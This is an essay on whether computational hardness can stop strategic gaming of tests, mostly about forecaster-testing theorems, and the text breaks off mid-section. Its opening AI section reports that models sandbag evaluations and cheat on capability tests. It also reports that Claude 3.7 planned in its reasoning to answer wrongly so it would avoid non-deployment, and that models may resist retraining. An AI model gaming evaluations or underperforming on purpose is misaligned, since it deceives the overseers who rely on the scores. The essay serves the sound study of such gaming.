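# Whether computational hardness can make AI evaluations resistant to strategic gaming

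## What is gaming a test, and what would computational hardness have to do to stop it?

A test is a procedure for finding out from an agent's behaviour whether it has some property that nobody can observe directly, such as a student's grasp of algebra, a forecaster's knowledge of the weather or the safety of an AI system. The tester is whoever designs and runs the test and acts on its verdict. Gaming the test means choosing answers to get the verdict one wants, whether or not it is true. Testers usually guard against gaming with secrecy, supervision and penalties. Computational hardness is another possible safeguard. An agent without the property could pass some tests in principle, but only by solving a problem too hard for any real agent. Cryptographers have relied on hard problems in this way since the 1970s, and researchers in other fields have tried to apply the idea to questionnaires,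 voting rules and tests of forecasters.

A good test has both completeness and soundness. It has completeness if an honest passer, meaning an agent that has the property being tested and answers truthfully, passes with high probability. It has soundness if an agent without the property passes only with low probability. A Spanish oral exam that fluent speakers pass 99 times in 100, and people with no Spanish pass once in 100, does well on both. Neither is useful alone, since a test that passes everybody has perfect completeness and a test that fails everybody has perfect soundness.

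Soundness against every conceivable agent is often too much to hope for. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) illustrates this with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Because any such conversation has a finite length, a table could list every possible conversation so far with a suitable next reply beside each, and a program that only looked up its replies would pass. But the table would be too large to build. An exchange of just 300 binary digits has 2³⁰⁰ possible transcripts, about 10⁹⁰, while the visible universe holds some 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson concludes that anyone who wants to call such a test impossible for a program has to argue about computing resources. Soundness that holds only against agents of limited computing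 power is called computational soundness.

### AI evaluations, and two directions of gaming

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for methods that draw conclusions about a system from examples of its behaviour, rather than from a mathematical proof or an argument about its design. Typically, a developer or an outside institute gives a language model biology questions or programming tasks and scores the results.

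The scores have consequences. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes evaluations before release as the core empirical method for gauging the safety of the most advanced systems. Developers use the results to decide whether to deploy, retrain or withhold a model, according to *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025). Regulators have also begun to attach duties to them. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) cites the EU AI Act among the frameworks that use capability thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny.

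A developer has a commercial interest in the result of an evaluation. A model that consistently pursues some goal has something like an interest too, since retraining might remove the goal and a model that is never deployed has little chance to act on it. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an early example, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was given a biology test along with documentation stating that high performance would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give enough wrong answers to stay under a 50% threshold. It then considered that the real test might be of its ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct answers. For any of this to happen, a model only needs to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, it does not need desires or consciousness.

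An agent can game a test by faking a property it lacks or hiding one it has. Volkswagen's diesel cars faked clean exhaust with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode while they lasted. Language models can fake abilities more crudely, by exploiting flaws in a task or its surroundings. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that such exploits can make a model appear to have solved a difficult task. A model can also hide dangerous skills by deliberately underperforming on a test of them, which researchers call sandbagging.

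A model that deliberately gives wrong answers in biology both hides its knowledge and fakes harmlessness. We can classify such cases by what the test measures directly. A biology exam measures knowledge, so deliberate wrong answers on it count as hiding, whatever the tester later infers about safety.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the length *n* of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, so two 100-digit numbers need about 10,000. An algorithm that took 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

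Theorists use "polynomial" as the formal stand-in for "feasible", but the match is imperfect. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm with 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one with *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Results of this kind also describe growth as inputs get longer and guarantee nothing about any particular length. A tester who wants to rely on hardness still has to choose a specific input size and have grounds for thinking it is big enough.

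NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. The standard example is factoring, which means splitting a whole number into primes. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes, and no calculator, to factor 8051. The plain method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which fails 22 times before 83 works and gives 97. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 97 × 83 = 8051. Pomerance suspected there was a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and ran out of time. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which school algebra splits into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The example also shows that a problem can be slow to solve by one method and quick by another.

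For long numbers with no such weakness, finding the factors takes vastly more steps than checking them. The fastest general method Aaronson could cite in 2011 takes a number of steps that grows roughly exponentially in the cube root of *n*. This is far fewer steps than trying every divisor, but it still grows faster than any polynomial.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. One example is scheduling exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. This is a form of graph colouring, in which each exam is a point, exams that share a student are linked, and each point must get one of three colours so that linked points differ. A fast algorithm for graph colouring would also factor numbers fast, but the reverse is probably false, because theorists have strong evidence that factoring is not NP-hard.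 Nearly all theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It contains all of NP and, theorists believe, much more. An example is perfect play in Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. A computer can explore one line of play, erase it from memory and start on the next, so the search takes a long time but little memory. A player who claims to have a forced win has no obvious short way to prove it, because the proof must cover every reply the opponent might make.

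Interactive proofs avoid that difficulty. In these proofs, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust, and catches false claims with high probability. In the textbook example, a wizard, Merlin, tries to convince King Arthur that two large networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. Arthur secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, shows Merlin the result and asks which network it came from.

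- If the networks differ, Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, can always tell. The proof has completeness.
- If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no trace of Arthur's choice, and Merlin can only guess. He survives one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. The proof has soundness.

Computing power does not help a lying Merlin, so soundness here does not depend on limiting it. It does depend on Merlin being unable to see what Arthur does in private. Complexity theorists have shown that a polynomial-time verifier can use interactive proofs to check any claim in PSPACE, including a claim about who wins at Hex. Other proof systems are only computationally sound. They assume that the prover is limited to polynomial time, and they rely on a further conjecture that forging a convincing argument would take longer than that.

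### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

Worst-case hardness means that no fast algorithm solves every instance of a problem, but most instances may still be easy. Suppose a tester draws a large whole number at random and asks for one of its prime factors. Half of all whole numbers are even, a third of the rest are multiples of 3, and a fifth of what then remains are multiples of 5. Only 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of numbers have none of these factors, so somebody who tries only 2, 3 and 5 will answer correctly about 73% of the time. This shortcut fails if the tester instead multiplies two large primes together. Bernstein (2006) notes in *Integer factorization* that finding one factor of such a number is just as difficult as factoring it completely. The choice of primes still matters. The number 8051 has no small prime factors, but it is easy to factor as a difference of squares because its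 two prime factors, 83 and 97, are close together.

Average-case hardness, the stronger property, means that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution matters as much as the problem. Graph colouring, for example, is NP-hard. The usual exact method, backtracking, colours points one at a time and backs up whenever it gets stuck, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Herbert Wilf proved in 1984 that on random graphs in which each pair of points has a fixed chance of a link, the expected number of steps stays below a constant however large the graph grows. These graphs are dense, so with three colours the search soon reaches four mutually linked points, which make a colouring impossible, and stops. For sparse graphs, which are more common in practice, Mann and Szajkó (2013), in *Average-case complexity of backtrack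 search for coloring sparse random graphs*, proved that the expected number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the graph when the average number of links per point stays constant.

Cryptographers met this problem early, because a code that resists attack on only a few keys protects nobody. A long average breaking time isn't enough either, since an attacker might need ages for a third of the keys and moments for the rest. Modern cryptography therefore starts from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no fast algorithm can reverse on random inputs with more than a negligible chance of success. Multiplying two large random primes is a familiar candidate. No one knows how to prove that one-way functions exist by assuming only that P ≠ NP, and *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys results that rule out several natural approaches. So even if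 we proved that gaming a test is NP-hard, we would still know little about how often an attempt to game it would succeed.

A tester can sometimes make up for moderate hardness by using many instances, but not if nearly all of them are easy. If a gamer can solve seven instances in ten and treats each one separately, the chance of solving twenty in a row is 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand.

### Three conditions for a hardness barrier

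For hardness to protect a tester, three things have to hold together:

1. The honest passer finds the test easy.
2. The gamer must solve a hard problem.
3. The tester can check the result cheaply.

A simple identity check meets all of them. Someone picks two random 500-digit primes, multiplies them and publishes the product. Later, someone claims to be that person, and the tester asks for the two primes and checks the answer with one multiplication. The real publisher can read the primes off a piece of paper, while an impostor has to factor a number of about a thousand digits.

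The protection fails if any one condition is missing. If the tester asks everybody to factor a thousand-digit number that came from someone else, everyone fails, including those the tester hoped to pass. If the tester asks for a winning strategy at Hex on a huge board, an honest expert might have one and an impostor might not, but the tester couldn't tell them apart without something like an interactive proof.

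The second condition is the most demanding, because "must" covers every route to a pass. The problem has to be hard on the instances the tester sets, at the size they use. It also has to be unavoidable, since an impostor who photographs the piece of paper never needs to factor anything. And its hardness is nearly always a conjecture, which a new algorithm could overturn. In the 1970s, a *Scientific American* column reported an estimate that one 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. Pomerance relates that it was factored in 1994, using a method he had invented in the meantime.

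The first and second conditions are in tension because the same test has to be easy for one agent and hard for another. In the identity check, the publisher has no more computing power than the impostor, but can pass because they made the number by multiplying two primes, which is easy, and kept the primes. But the check only shows that someone has the two primes, and few testers care about that. A tester who wants to know about forecasting skill, truthfulness or safety needs a hard problem that is easy for an agent with that property. Theorists have looked for such a problem in forecasting, with a test built on factoring, and in elections, where they hoped to keep sincere voting easy while making a profitable strategic vote NP-hard to find.

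## How can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a fair test?

Theorists turned to computational hardness after proving that ordinary tests of forecasters fail. Under broad conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the true odds can pass any test that is fair to one who knows them, provided the uninformed forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computing power.

In the standard setting, a forecaster announces each evening the probability of rain the next day. After *n* days, the tester applies a rule to the record of forecasts and outcomes and announces a pass or a fail. The forecaster knows this rule from the start. Some process determines the true probability of rain on each day given the weather so far. The honest passer knows the process and announces these probabilities.

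A test is fair if it has completeness for every process, meaning that a forecaster who knows the process and reports its probabilities honestly is very likely to pass, whatever the process is. An ignorant forecaster knows nothing about the process and chooses forecasts only to pass. It passes ignorantly if it has a high probability of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes. Theorists require very little soundness here, only that an ignorant forecaster have a serious chance of failing on at least one sequence.

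### Calibration

A single forecast is hard to fault, since rain after a 25% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Testers therefore look at many forecasts together, and a common standard is calibration. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid defined a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra express this as a score in their survey *Calibration* (2011). For each probability *p* that the forecaster used, the tester squares the gap between *p* and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast, then weights the result by those days' share of all days. The score is the sum of these terms, and it tends to zero for a well-calibrated forecaster.

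The table extends an example of theirs to ten days that are alternately dry and wet.

| Forecaster | Forecast on the five dry days | Forecast on the five wet days | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 90% | 0.01 |
| D | 70% | 70% | 0.04 |

D, who expects too much rain, scores badly on calibration, and so do some real pundits. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. But A, who knows only how often it rains, gets the same perfect score as B and a better one than C.

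A needed to know that it rains half the time. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can do without even that. They constructed a randomised rule whose calibration score tends to zero on every sequence of outcomes, with probability approaching 1. The rule has to be randomised because, under a fixed rule, the weather could happen to be wet whenever the forecast was below 50% and dry otherwise, and the score would never fall below 0.25. The weather can't reliably follow that pattern if each forecast depends on a fresh random draw.

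Adding checks can expose a particular forecaster, but it can't stop every forecaster who knows nothing from passing. Suppose the weather repeats two wet days followed by two dry days, and a forecaster says 50% every day. The forecasts match the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but a tester who separately checked the days that follow two dry ones would find that it always rains on them. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any countable collection of such checks, even the collection of all those a computer program could carry out, some forecasting scheme satisfies them all on every sequence.

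### Sandroni's theorem

The weakness isn't peculiar to calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved the following for all tests with a fixed deadline:

> Suppose a test ends after *n* days and its result depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. Suppose also that, whatever process generates the outcomes, a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Then there is a randomised forecasting rule that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of *n* outcomes.

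If the honest passer has a 95% chance of passing, so does the ignorant forecaster, whatever the weather does.

A one-day test shows how fairness helps an ignorant forecaster. Suppose the forecaster says 50%. If the tester fails that forecast whenever it rains, or whenever it is dry, then an expert who correctly believes that the odds are even will fail half the time, far above the 5% limit. A fair tester therefore has to pass a forecast of 50% whatever the weather, and the ignorant forecaster can say 50%. Over thirty days, always saying 50% no longer works, because a fair tester can fail those forecasts on one weather sequence in twenty, and a month without rain may be among them. The ignorant forecaster then has to choose at random among forecasting rules, and the proof shows that a good enough mixture of rules always exists.

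1. Imagine a game between the forecaster and an opponent, Nature. Nature picks a sequence of *n* outcomes. The forecaster picks a rule that gives a forecast for each day from the weather so far. The forecaster wins if the rule passes the test on that sequence, and otherwise Nature wins. Both players may choose at random, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy.
2. A mixed strategy for Nature assigns a probability to every sequence of outcomes. It is therefore a process like any other.
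3. Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's mixed strategy, though not the sequence that Nature would draw from it. The forecaster could work out the true probability of rain each day and announce it. That is exactly what an honest passer does, so by completeness the forecaster would win with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. The minimax theorem says that in a game of this kind, a player who could secure some chance of winning by replying to each of the opponent's mixed strategies can secure the same chance with a single mixed strategy, chosen without knowing the opponent's. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a player who knows the opponent's odds can at least break even on average, and so can a player who knows nothing and picks each move a third of the time.
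5. The forecaster therefore has one mixed strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε whatever Nature does, including when Nature simply picks one particular sequence.

Foster and Vohra trace the result to the second step. Nature gains nothing by randomising over processes, because a random choice among processes is itself a process. For example, tossing a coin to choose between a wet climate and a dry one creates a third process, and a fair test must also pass an expert who knows that process.

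The minimax theorem guarantees that a winning mixture exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. With forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, even a ten-day test allows 11¹⁰²³ different rules, a number with more than a thousand digits.

### Two strategies that work

For some tests, the ignorant forecaster's strategy is easy to write down. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers a tester who only compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. The forecaster says 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when they have been exactly right. The running total of forecasts then never differs from the number of rainy days by more than a half. After 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of rain, even though nearly every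 forecast was an unjustified 0% or 100%.

*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives a strategy for passing a test that scores each forecast. A forecast below 50% on a wet day, or of 50% or more on a dry day, earns a penalty point. Any other forecast earns a credit. The forecaster fails if, after some minimum number of days, penalties exceed credits by more than a small fixed amount per day. An honest forecaster earns at least as many credits as penalties on average, so the test is fair if the minimum is long enough.

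The ignorant forecaster always says either 25% (low) or 75% (high), and keeps a tally for each of penalties minus credits so far. A negative tally counts as zero. The probability of a low forecast is the high tally's share of the total, so if the high tally is 3 and the low tally is 1, the forecaster says 25% with probability 3/4. If the high tally is zero, the forecaster says 75%.

To see why this works, follow the sum of the squares of the tallies, which is now 3² + 1² = 10.

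- If it rains, the low tally rises to 2 with probability 3/4, which makes the sum 13, and the high tally falls to 2 with probability 1/4, which makes it 5. The average is 11.
- If it stays dry, the low tally falls to 0 with probability 3/4, which makes the sum 9, and the high tally rises to 4 with probability 1/4, which makes it 17. The average is again 11.

Whatever the weather, the sum grows by at most 1 a day on average. After *n* days the tallies are therefore at most about √*n*, and the expected excess of penalties per day is at most √(2/*n*), which is about 0.014 after 10,000 days. Hu and Shmaya derive the result from a general theorem by David Blackwell about repeated games.

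### Longer tests and higher stakes

Sandroni's theorem assumes a fixed deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to testers who can collect data forever and fail the forecaster at any point, provided that the verdict on a given day does not depend on forecasts for later days. An ignorant forecaster can still pass any fair test of this kind with a probability arbitrarily close to the minimum that the test guarantees to an honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

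Penalties don't keep out ignorant forecasters either. Suppose the tester pays for the forecasts in advance and fines anyone who fails. If an honest expert has a 5% chance of failing and the fine is 1,000, the payment has to be at least 50 to attract the expert. An ignorant forecaster also has about a 5% chance of failing, so a payment just above 50 attracts both. Raising the fine raises the necessary payment in proportion.

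Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, went further and let the tester wait for the entire infinite record before deciding, while the forecaster announces only the next day's probability each day. The ignorant forecaster can still pass every fair test that is a "Borel" function of the record, a technical condition that practically any rule a tester could write down will meet. Shmaya also proved that there is a fair test outside this class that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

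All these results assume that the forecaster knows the test. They still hold if the tester draws a test at random from a known list, since a lottery over fair tests is itself a fair test. They no longer apply if the forecaster can't even guess the odds of each test being drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni show that for any one mixture of forecasts, there is a test that passes honest experts at least half the time but almost certainly fails that mixture on some sequence of outcomes. A tester who relies on this result has to keep the whole method of choosing tests unpredictable.

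### Ways out that do not rely on computation

Besides limiting the forecaster's computing power, a tester can avoid these results by asking for more information, accepting a less fair test, bringing in a rival expert or changing the payments.

**Asking for counterfactual forecasts.** A real weather expert could say at the outset what they would forecast after every possible run of wet and dry days, including runs that never happen. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, ask for such a complete theory. A theory passes their test if the actual weather falls in a set of infinite sequences chosen for that theory. The weather is certain to fall in this set if the theory is right, but most other theories give the set zero probability. For example, if the theory is that every day is a fair coin toss, the set can be the sequences in which the frequency of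 rain tends to one half. They proved that, for some test of this type, every ignorant forecaster is certain to fail on infinitely many sequences, however the forecaster randomises.

Their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test without that assumption, but the practical difficulties remain. A complete theory of thirty days of weather contains over a billion forecasts, one for each possible history, and the tester may wait a very long time for a result. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that for any number of days fixed in advance, the ignorant forecaster can avoid failing for that long with nearly the same probability as an honest forecaster, even when the tester sees the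 complete theory, so a tester with a deadline still faces the problem in Sandroni's theorem.

**Giving up fairness to every process.** A tester often has some idea of what the weather might be like. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) supposes that the tester has a prior, meaning a probability for each possible process, and uses it to make forecasts that are updated as data come in. To pass, the expert must give the actual weather a higher probability than the tester's forecasts do, and must keep differing from those forecasts by enough. The second requirement stops an ignorant forecaster from making risky forecasts until they are ahead and then copying the tester forever. Under the tester's prior, an ignorant forecaster has zero probability of meeting both requirements.

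Stewart's test can fail a true expert, but only when the tester's own forecasts approach the true probabilities quickly, in which case the tester hardly needs an expert. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee depends on the tester's prior, so the test may give the wrong verdict if the weather is of a kind the tester thought very unlikely.

Other theorists restrict the possible processes without attaching probabilities to them. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 90% every day or 10% every day, and the tester accepts no other theory. The ignorant forecaster now has to guess, and over a long test can't guarantee much more than an even chance of passing. Sandroni's proof fails here because an expert may no longer announce a process that chooses between the two climates by coin toss.

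*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a much larger class of processes, those that a forecaster can learn from data and eventually predict well. Its test requires the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, but an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

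Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, showed that a class of processes allows a test that reaches a verdict in finite time if and only if some prior over the class leads to forecasts very different from those of every process in it. The best test then compares how likely the actual weather was under the expert's forecasts with how likely it was under the forecasts from such a prior.

Pomatto also shows that this comparison works badly if the expert may announce any forecast. The ignorant forecaster takes the tester's benchmark, picks one sequence of outcomes at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the others. The new forecast gives every other sequence a higher probability than the benchmark does, so in a ten-day test the forecaster fails only if the weather matches the excluded sequence, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

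A test that restricts the class of processes will fail a true expert whenever the real process lies outside it. A narrow class may also make the expert unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a tester who already knows that each day is an independent toss of the same biased coin can estimate the bias from the record.

When a test compares several experts, an ignorant forecaster doesn't know what the others will say, and so doesn't fully know the test. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks whether each expert is calibrated on the days when the others made particular forecasts. On the days when one expert says 30% and another says 70%, the frequency of rain can match at most one of these forecasts. An expert who knows the process is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares two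 experts by how likely each thought the actual outcomes were. If one of them is informed, the test identifies that expert within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

These tests need at least one informed expert. Foster and Vohra cite another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, that if nobody is informed, several ignorant forecasters working independently can all pass. A ranking also doesn't show whether the winner is any good. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) give the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains. A forecaster who always says 60% will beat one who always says 10%, even though both are wrong.

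**Paying experts who can learn more.** Fines fail in the earlier argument because the payment must attract even an expert who knows the outcome is a toss-up. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) changes the setup by letting the informed expert investigate further. In its example, the expert receives 250, predicts that one of two possible outcomes will not happen, and pays 600 if it does.

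The ignorant forecaster can do no better than toss a coin, so it expects 250 − 300 = −50 and declines. An informed expert who thinks the odds are even can spend 50 on evidence that is right three times in four. This lowers the expected fine to 150, so the expert expects 250 − 150 − 50 = 50 and accepts. An expert who already knows that one outcome is at least twice as likely as the other expects 50 or more without buying any evidence. If no one could investigate, the tester would have to cut the fine to 500 to attract every informed expert, and the ignorant forecaster would then have no reason to refuse.

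This assumes the ignorant forecaster prepares for the worst case, but people who know nothing are often confident. Somebody who is wrongly 90% sure of one outcome will rule out the other, expect to gain 250 − 60 = 190, and accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if the tester doesn't know what ignorant forecasters believe, no contract can attract every informed expert and deter every ignorant one.

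## Can a test demand more computing power than an ignorant forecaster has?

Sandroni's theorem sets no limit on how long the ignorant forecaster can spend computing a strategy, but many tests are easy to game in far less time. Hu and Shmaya note that theorists have found polynomial-time strategies for passing every calibration test. Drucker's *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2011) gives an explicit algorithm for a different task, in which the forecaster chooses when to predict the share of wet days over some period that follows. The algorithm uses no knowledge of the weather, yet it can get within one percentage point of the right answer 99% of the time for any sequence of wet and dry days.

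If certain well-studied problems are as hard as theorists believe, some fast tests have no fast gaming strategy. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow and the economist Rakesh Vohra showed this in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006). The result matters to testers because they need fast tests. Foster and Vohra call the opposite claim, that every fast test has a fast gaming strategy, a natural conjecture. The 2006 paper keeps the setting of Sandroni's theorem, in which a fair test fails an honest expert with probability at most ε, but limits how fast the forecaster's running time can grow with *n*, the number of days.

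### A sequence built to defeat a forecaster

Suppose the forecaster is a computer program that doesn't randomise, and the tester has a copy. The tester can run it to find weather that it predicts badly. If the program's first forecast gives rain a probability above 50%, the tester writes down "dry", and otherwise "wet". The tester then feeds this outcome to the program as if it had happened, reads the next forecast, and again writes down the outcome with the lower probability. The program gives each outcome on the list a probability of at most 1/2. It therefore gives the first five together at most 1/32, or about 3%, and all *n* together at most 1/2ⁿ. Logicians call this kind of construction diagonalisation.

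The test compares the actual weather with the list. If they differ on any day, everyone passes. If they match, the test multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to each day's outcome and fails the forecaster if the product is below ε.

An honest expert fails with probability below ε, because failing requires the list to have a true probability below ε and then happen. But the program is certain to fail if the weather follows the list.

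A single sequence of outcomes can defeat many programs. Fortnow and Vohra number the programs and give them turns in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, ... Each day's outcome is the one to which the program whose turn it is assigns the lower probability. With ε at 5%, five turns are enough to defeat a program. Program 1 has had five turns by day 11, and program 100 by day 5,456. Every program keeps getting turns, so the same infinite sequence eventually defeats every program that runs within a given time limit *t*(*n*). For programs that randomise, the tester picks the outcome that the program is more likely to give the lower probability.

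In *Efficient testing of forecasts*, Chang and Lyuu (2010) studied forecasters who pick a program at random, with any odds they like, and then use it for every forecast. They proved that these forecasters still cannot achieve the guarantee in Sandroni's theorem. Whatever odds they choose, a finite number of programs must have nearly all the probability. If the first thousand programs have 99% of it, the sequence above has given each of them five turns by day 504,506.

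Chang and Lyuu also found that Sandroni's theorem no longer applies if the tester doesn't tell the forecaster how long the test will last. This is compatible with Olszewski and Sandroni's result on open-ended tests, which concerns a single test with a small total risk of ever failing an honest expert. If the tester has a separate test for each possible length, each test can have its own small risk of failing an honest expert.

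The diagonal test needs no unproved assumption about hard problems. But the tester has to run the forecasters' programs, so the test takes longer than any of them, by a factor polynomial in *n*. A tester with less computing power than the forecaster therefore needs a different test. Fortnow and Vohra call the result unsurprising. It is mainly useful for showing that Sandroni's theorem depends on giving the forecaster unlimited computing power.

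### The factoring test

Fortnow and Vohra's second test relies on factors being harder to find than to check. It represents the weather as a string of binary digits, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. The test uses only strings that consist of a number followed by its prime factors, largest first.

The number 8051 has thirteen binary digits, 1111101110011. Its factors, 97 and 83, have seven each, 1100001 and 1010011. (The full encoding also records how often each prime occurs, which is once here.) Suppose the first thirteen days of weather encode 8051. The forecaster keeps giving a probability of rain each evening for the next fourteen days.

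- If those fourteen days encode anything other than 97 and 83, the forecaster passes.
- If they encode 97 and 83, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual weather on each of the fourteen days. The forecaster fails if the product is below ε.

The table shows three forecasters when the factors do appear and ε is 5%.

| Probability given to the actual weather each day | Product over fourteen days | Result |
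|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00006 | Fail |
| 80% | 0.044 | Fail |
| 99% | 0.87 | Pass |

The tester only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, and both tasks take polynomial time. Fortnow and Vohra reduce the running time to linear, meaning proportional to the length of the record, by padding the record with days that don't count. If checking took *n*³ steps, the tester could stretch a 27-day record to 19,683 days, or about 54 years. Linear time therefore limits the average work per day of data, but the test may still take decades to reach a verdict.

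**Why an honest expert passes.** Let P(*m*) be the probability that the weather begins by encoding the number *m*, and let Q(*m*) be the probability that the correct factors follow once it has. An expert who knows the process gives the factors exactly the probability Q(*m*). The expert fails only if Q(*m*) is below ε and the factors appear all the same. For any one number, the probability of seeing it followed by its factors is P(*m*) × Q(*m*). Adding over all numbers for which Q(*m*) is below ε gives

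chance of failing = Σ P(*m*) Q(*m*) < ε Σ P(*m*) ≤ ε.

An expert who correctly believes that the weather is a series of fair coin tosses gives the factors a probability of 1 in 16,384 after 8051. The expert will fail if the factors appear, but that happens only once in 16,384 times.

**Why an ignorant forecaster has to factor.** To pass ignorantly, a forecaster must be likely to pass even when a number's factors follow it, and so must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε after every number. Anyone with a copy of such a forecaster could use it to factor a number *m*:

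1. Feed the forecaster the binary digits of *m* as the weather so far.
2. Read its forecast for the next day, and draw "wet" or "dry" at random with that probability.
3. Feed it the result as the next day's weather, and continue until there are enough digits for the factors.
4. Multiply the resulting numbers to see whether they give *m*. If they don't, start again.

Each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, so it takes about 1/ε attempts on average. If ε is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 64% after twenty attempts and more than 99% after a hundred. If the forecaster runs in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure. A fast forecaster who could pass the test ignorantly could therefore be used to factor any number quickly. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so Drucker rightly describes the result as evidence that ignorant strategies can take more than polynomial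 time.

Sandroni's theorem still holds for this test, and the strategy it guarantees is simple. The ignorant forecaster waits for 8051 to appear, factors it, and each day assigns 99% probability to the weather that would encode the factors, 97 and 83. If the weather doesn't encode them, every forecaster passes. This forecaster has learned nothing about the weather, so the test detects only the ability to factor.

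### Random primes

So far the argument shows only that a fast forecaster must fail after some numbers, which might be rare. Fortnow and Vohra address this in their conclusion by supposing that nature draws two large primes at random and the weather encodes their product, followed by the primes. The test stays the same. A forecaster who passes half the time must give the right factors a probability of at least ε for about half of all such products, and the procedure above would then factor those products. If such products are as hard to factor as cryptographers assume, a fast forecaster who doesn't know the primes has only a negligible chance of passing.

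This is much stronger than failing on some unspecified sequence, because we know what kind of weather would expose the forecaster and how often. But with a product of 2,048 binary digits, a common size in cryptography, the test would take more than eleven years, because the product needs 2,048 days of weather and its factors need another 2,048.

Foster and Vohra later wrote that the factoring result suggests the ignorant forecaster's running time must be at least exponential in *n*. This is too strong, since the best known factoring methods take fewer steps. They also concluded that we should be sceptical of a forecast when the forecaster passes a simple test but is vastly more complicated than the test. This rule would also cast doubt on honest forecasters, since weather services use computer models far more complicated than any test of calibration.

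### A test built on interactive proofs

Factoring is probably not NP-hard, so somebody could discover a fast factoring algorithm without changing much else in complexity theory. Fortnow and Vohra's third test relies on a safer assumption, that not every problem in PSPACE, such as determining who wins at Hex, has a fast algorithm. Since a forced win at Hex has no obvious short proof, the weather has to encode a complete interactive proof, with Arthur's questions and Merlin's answers.

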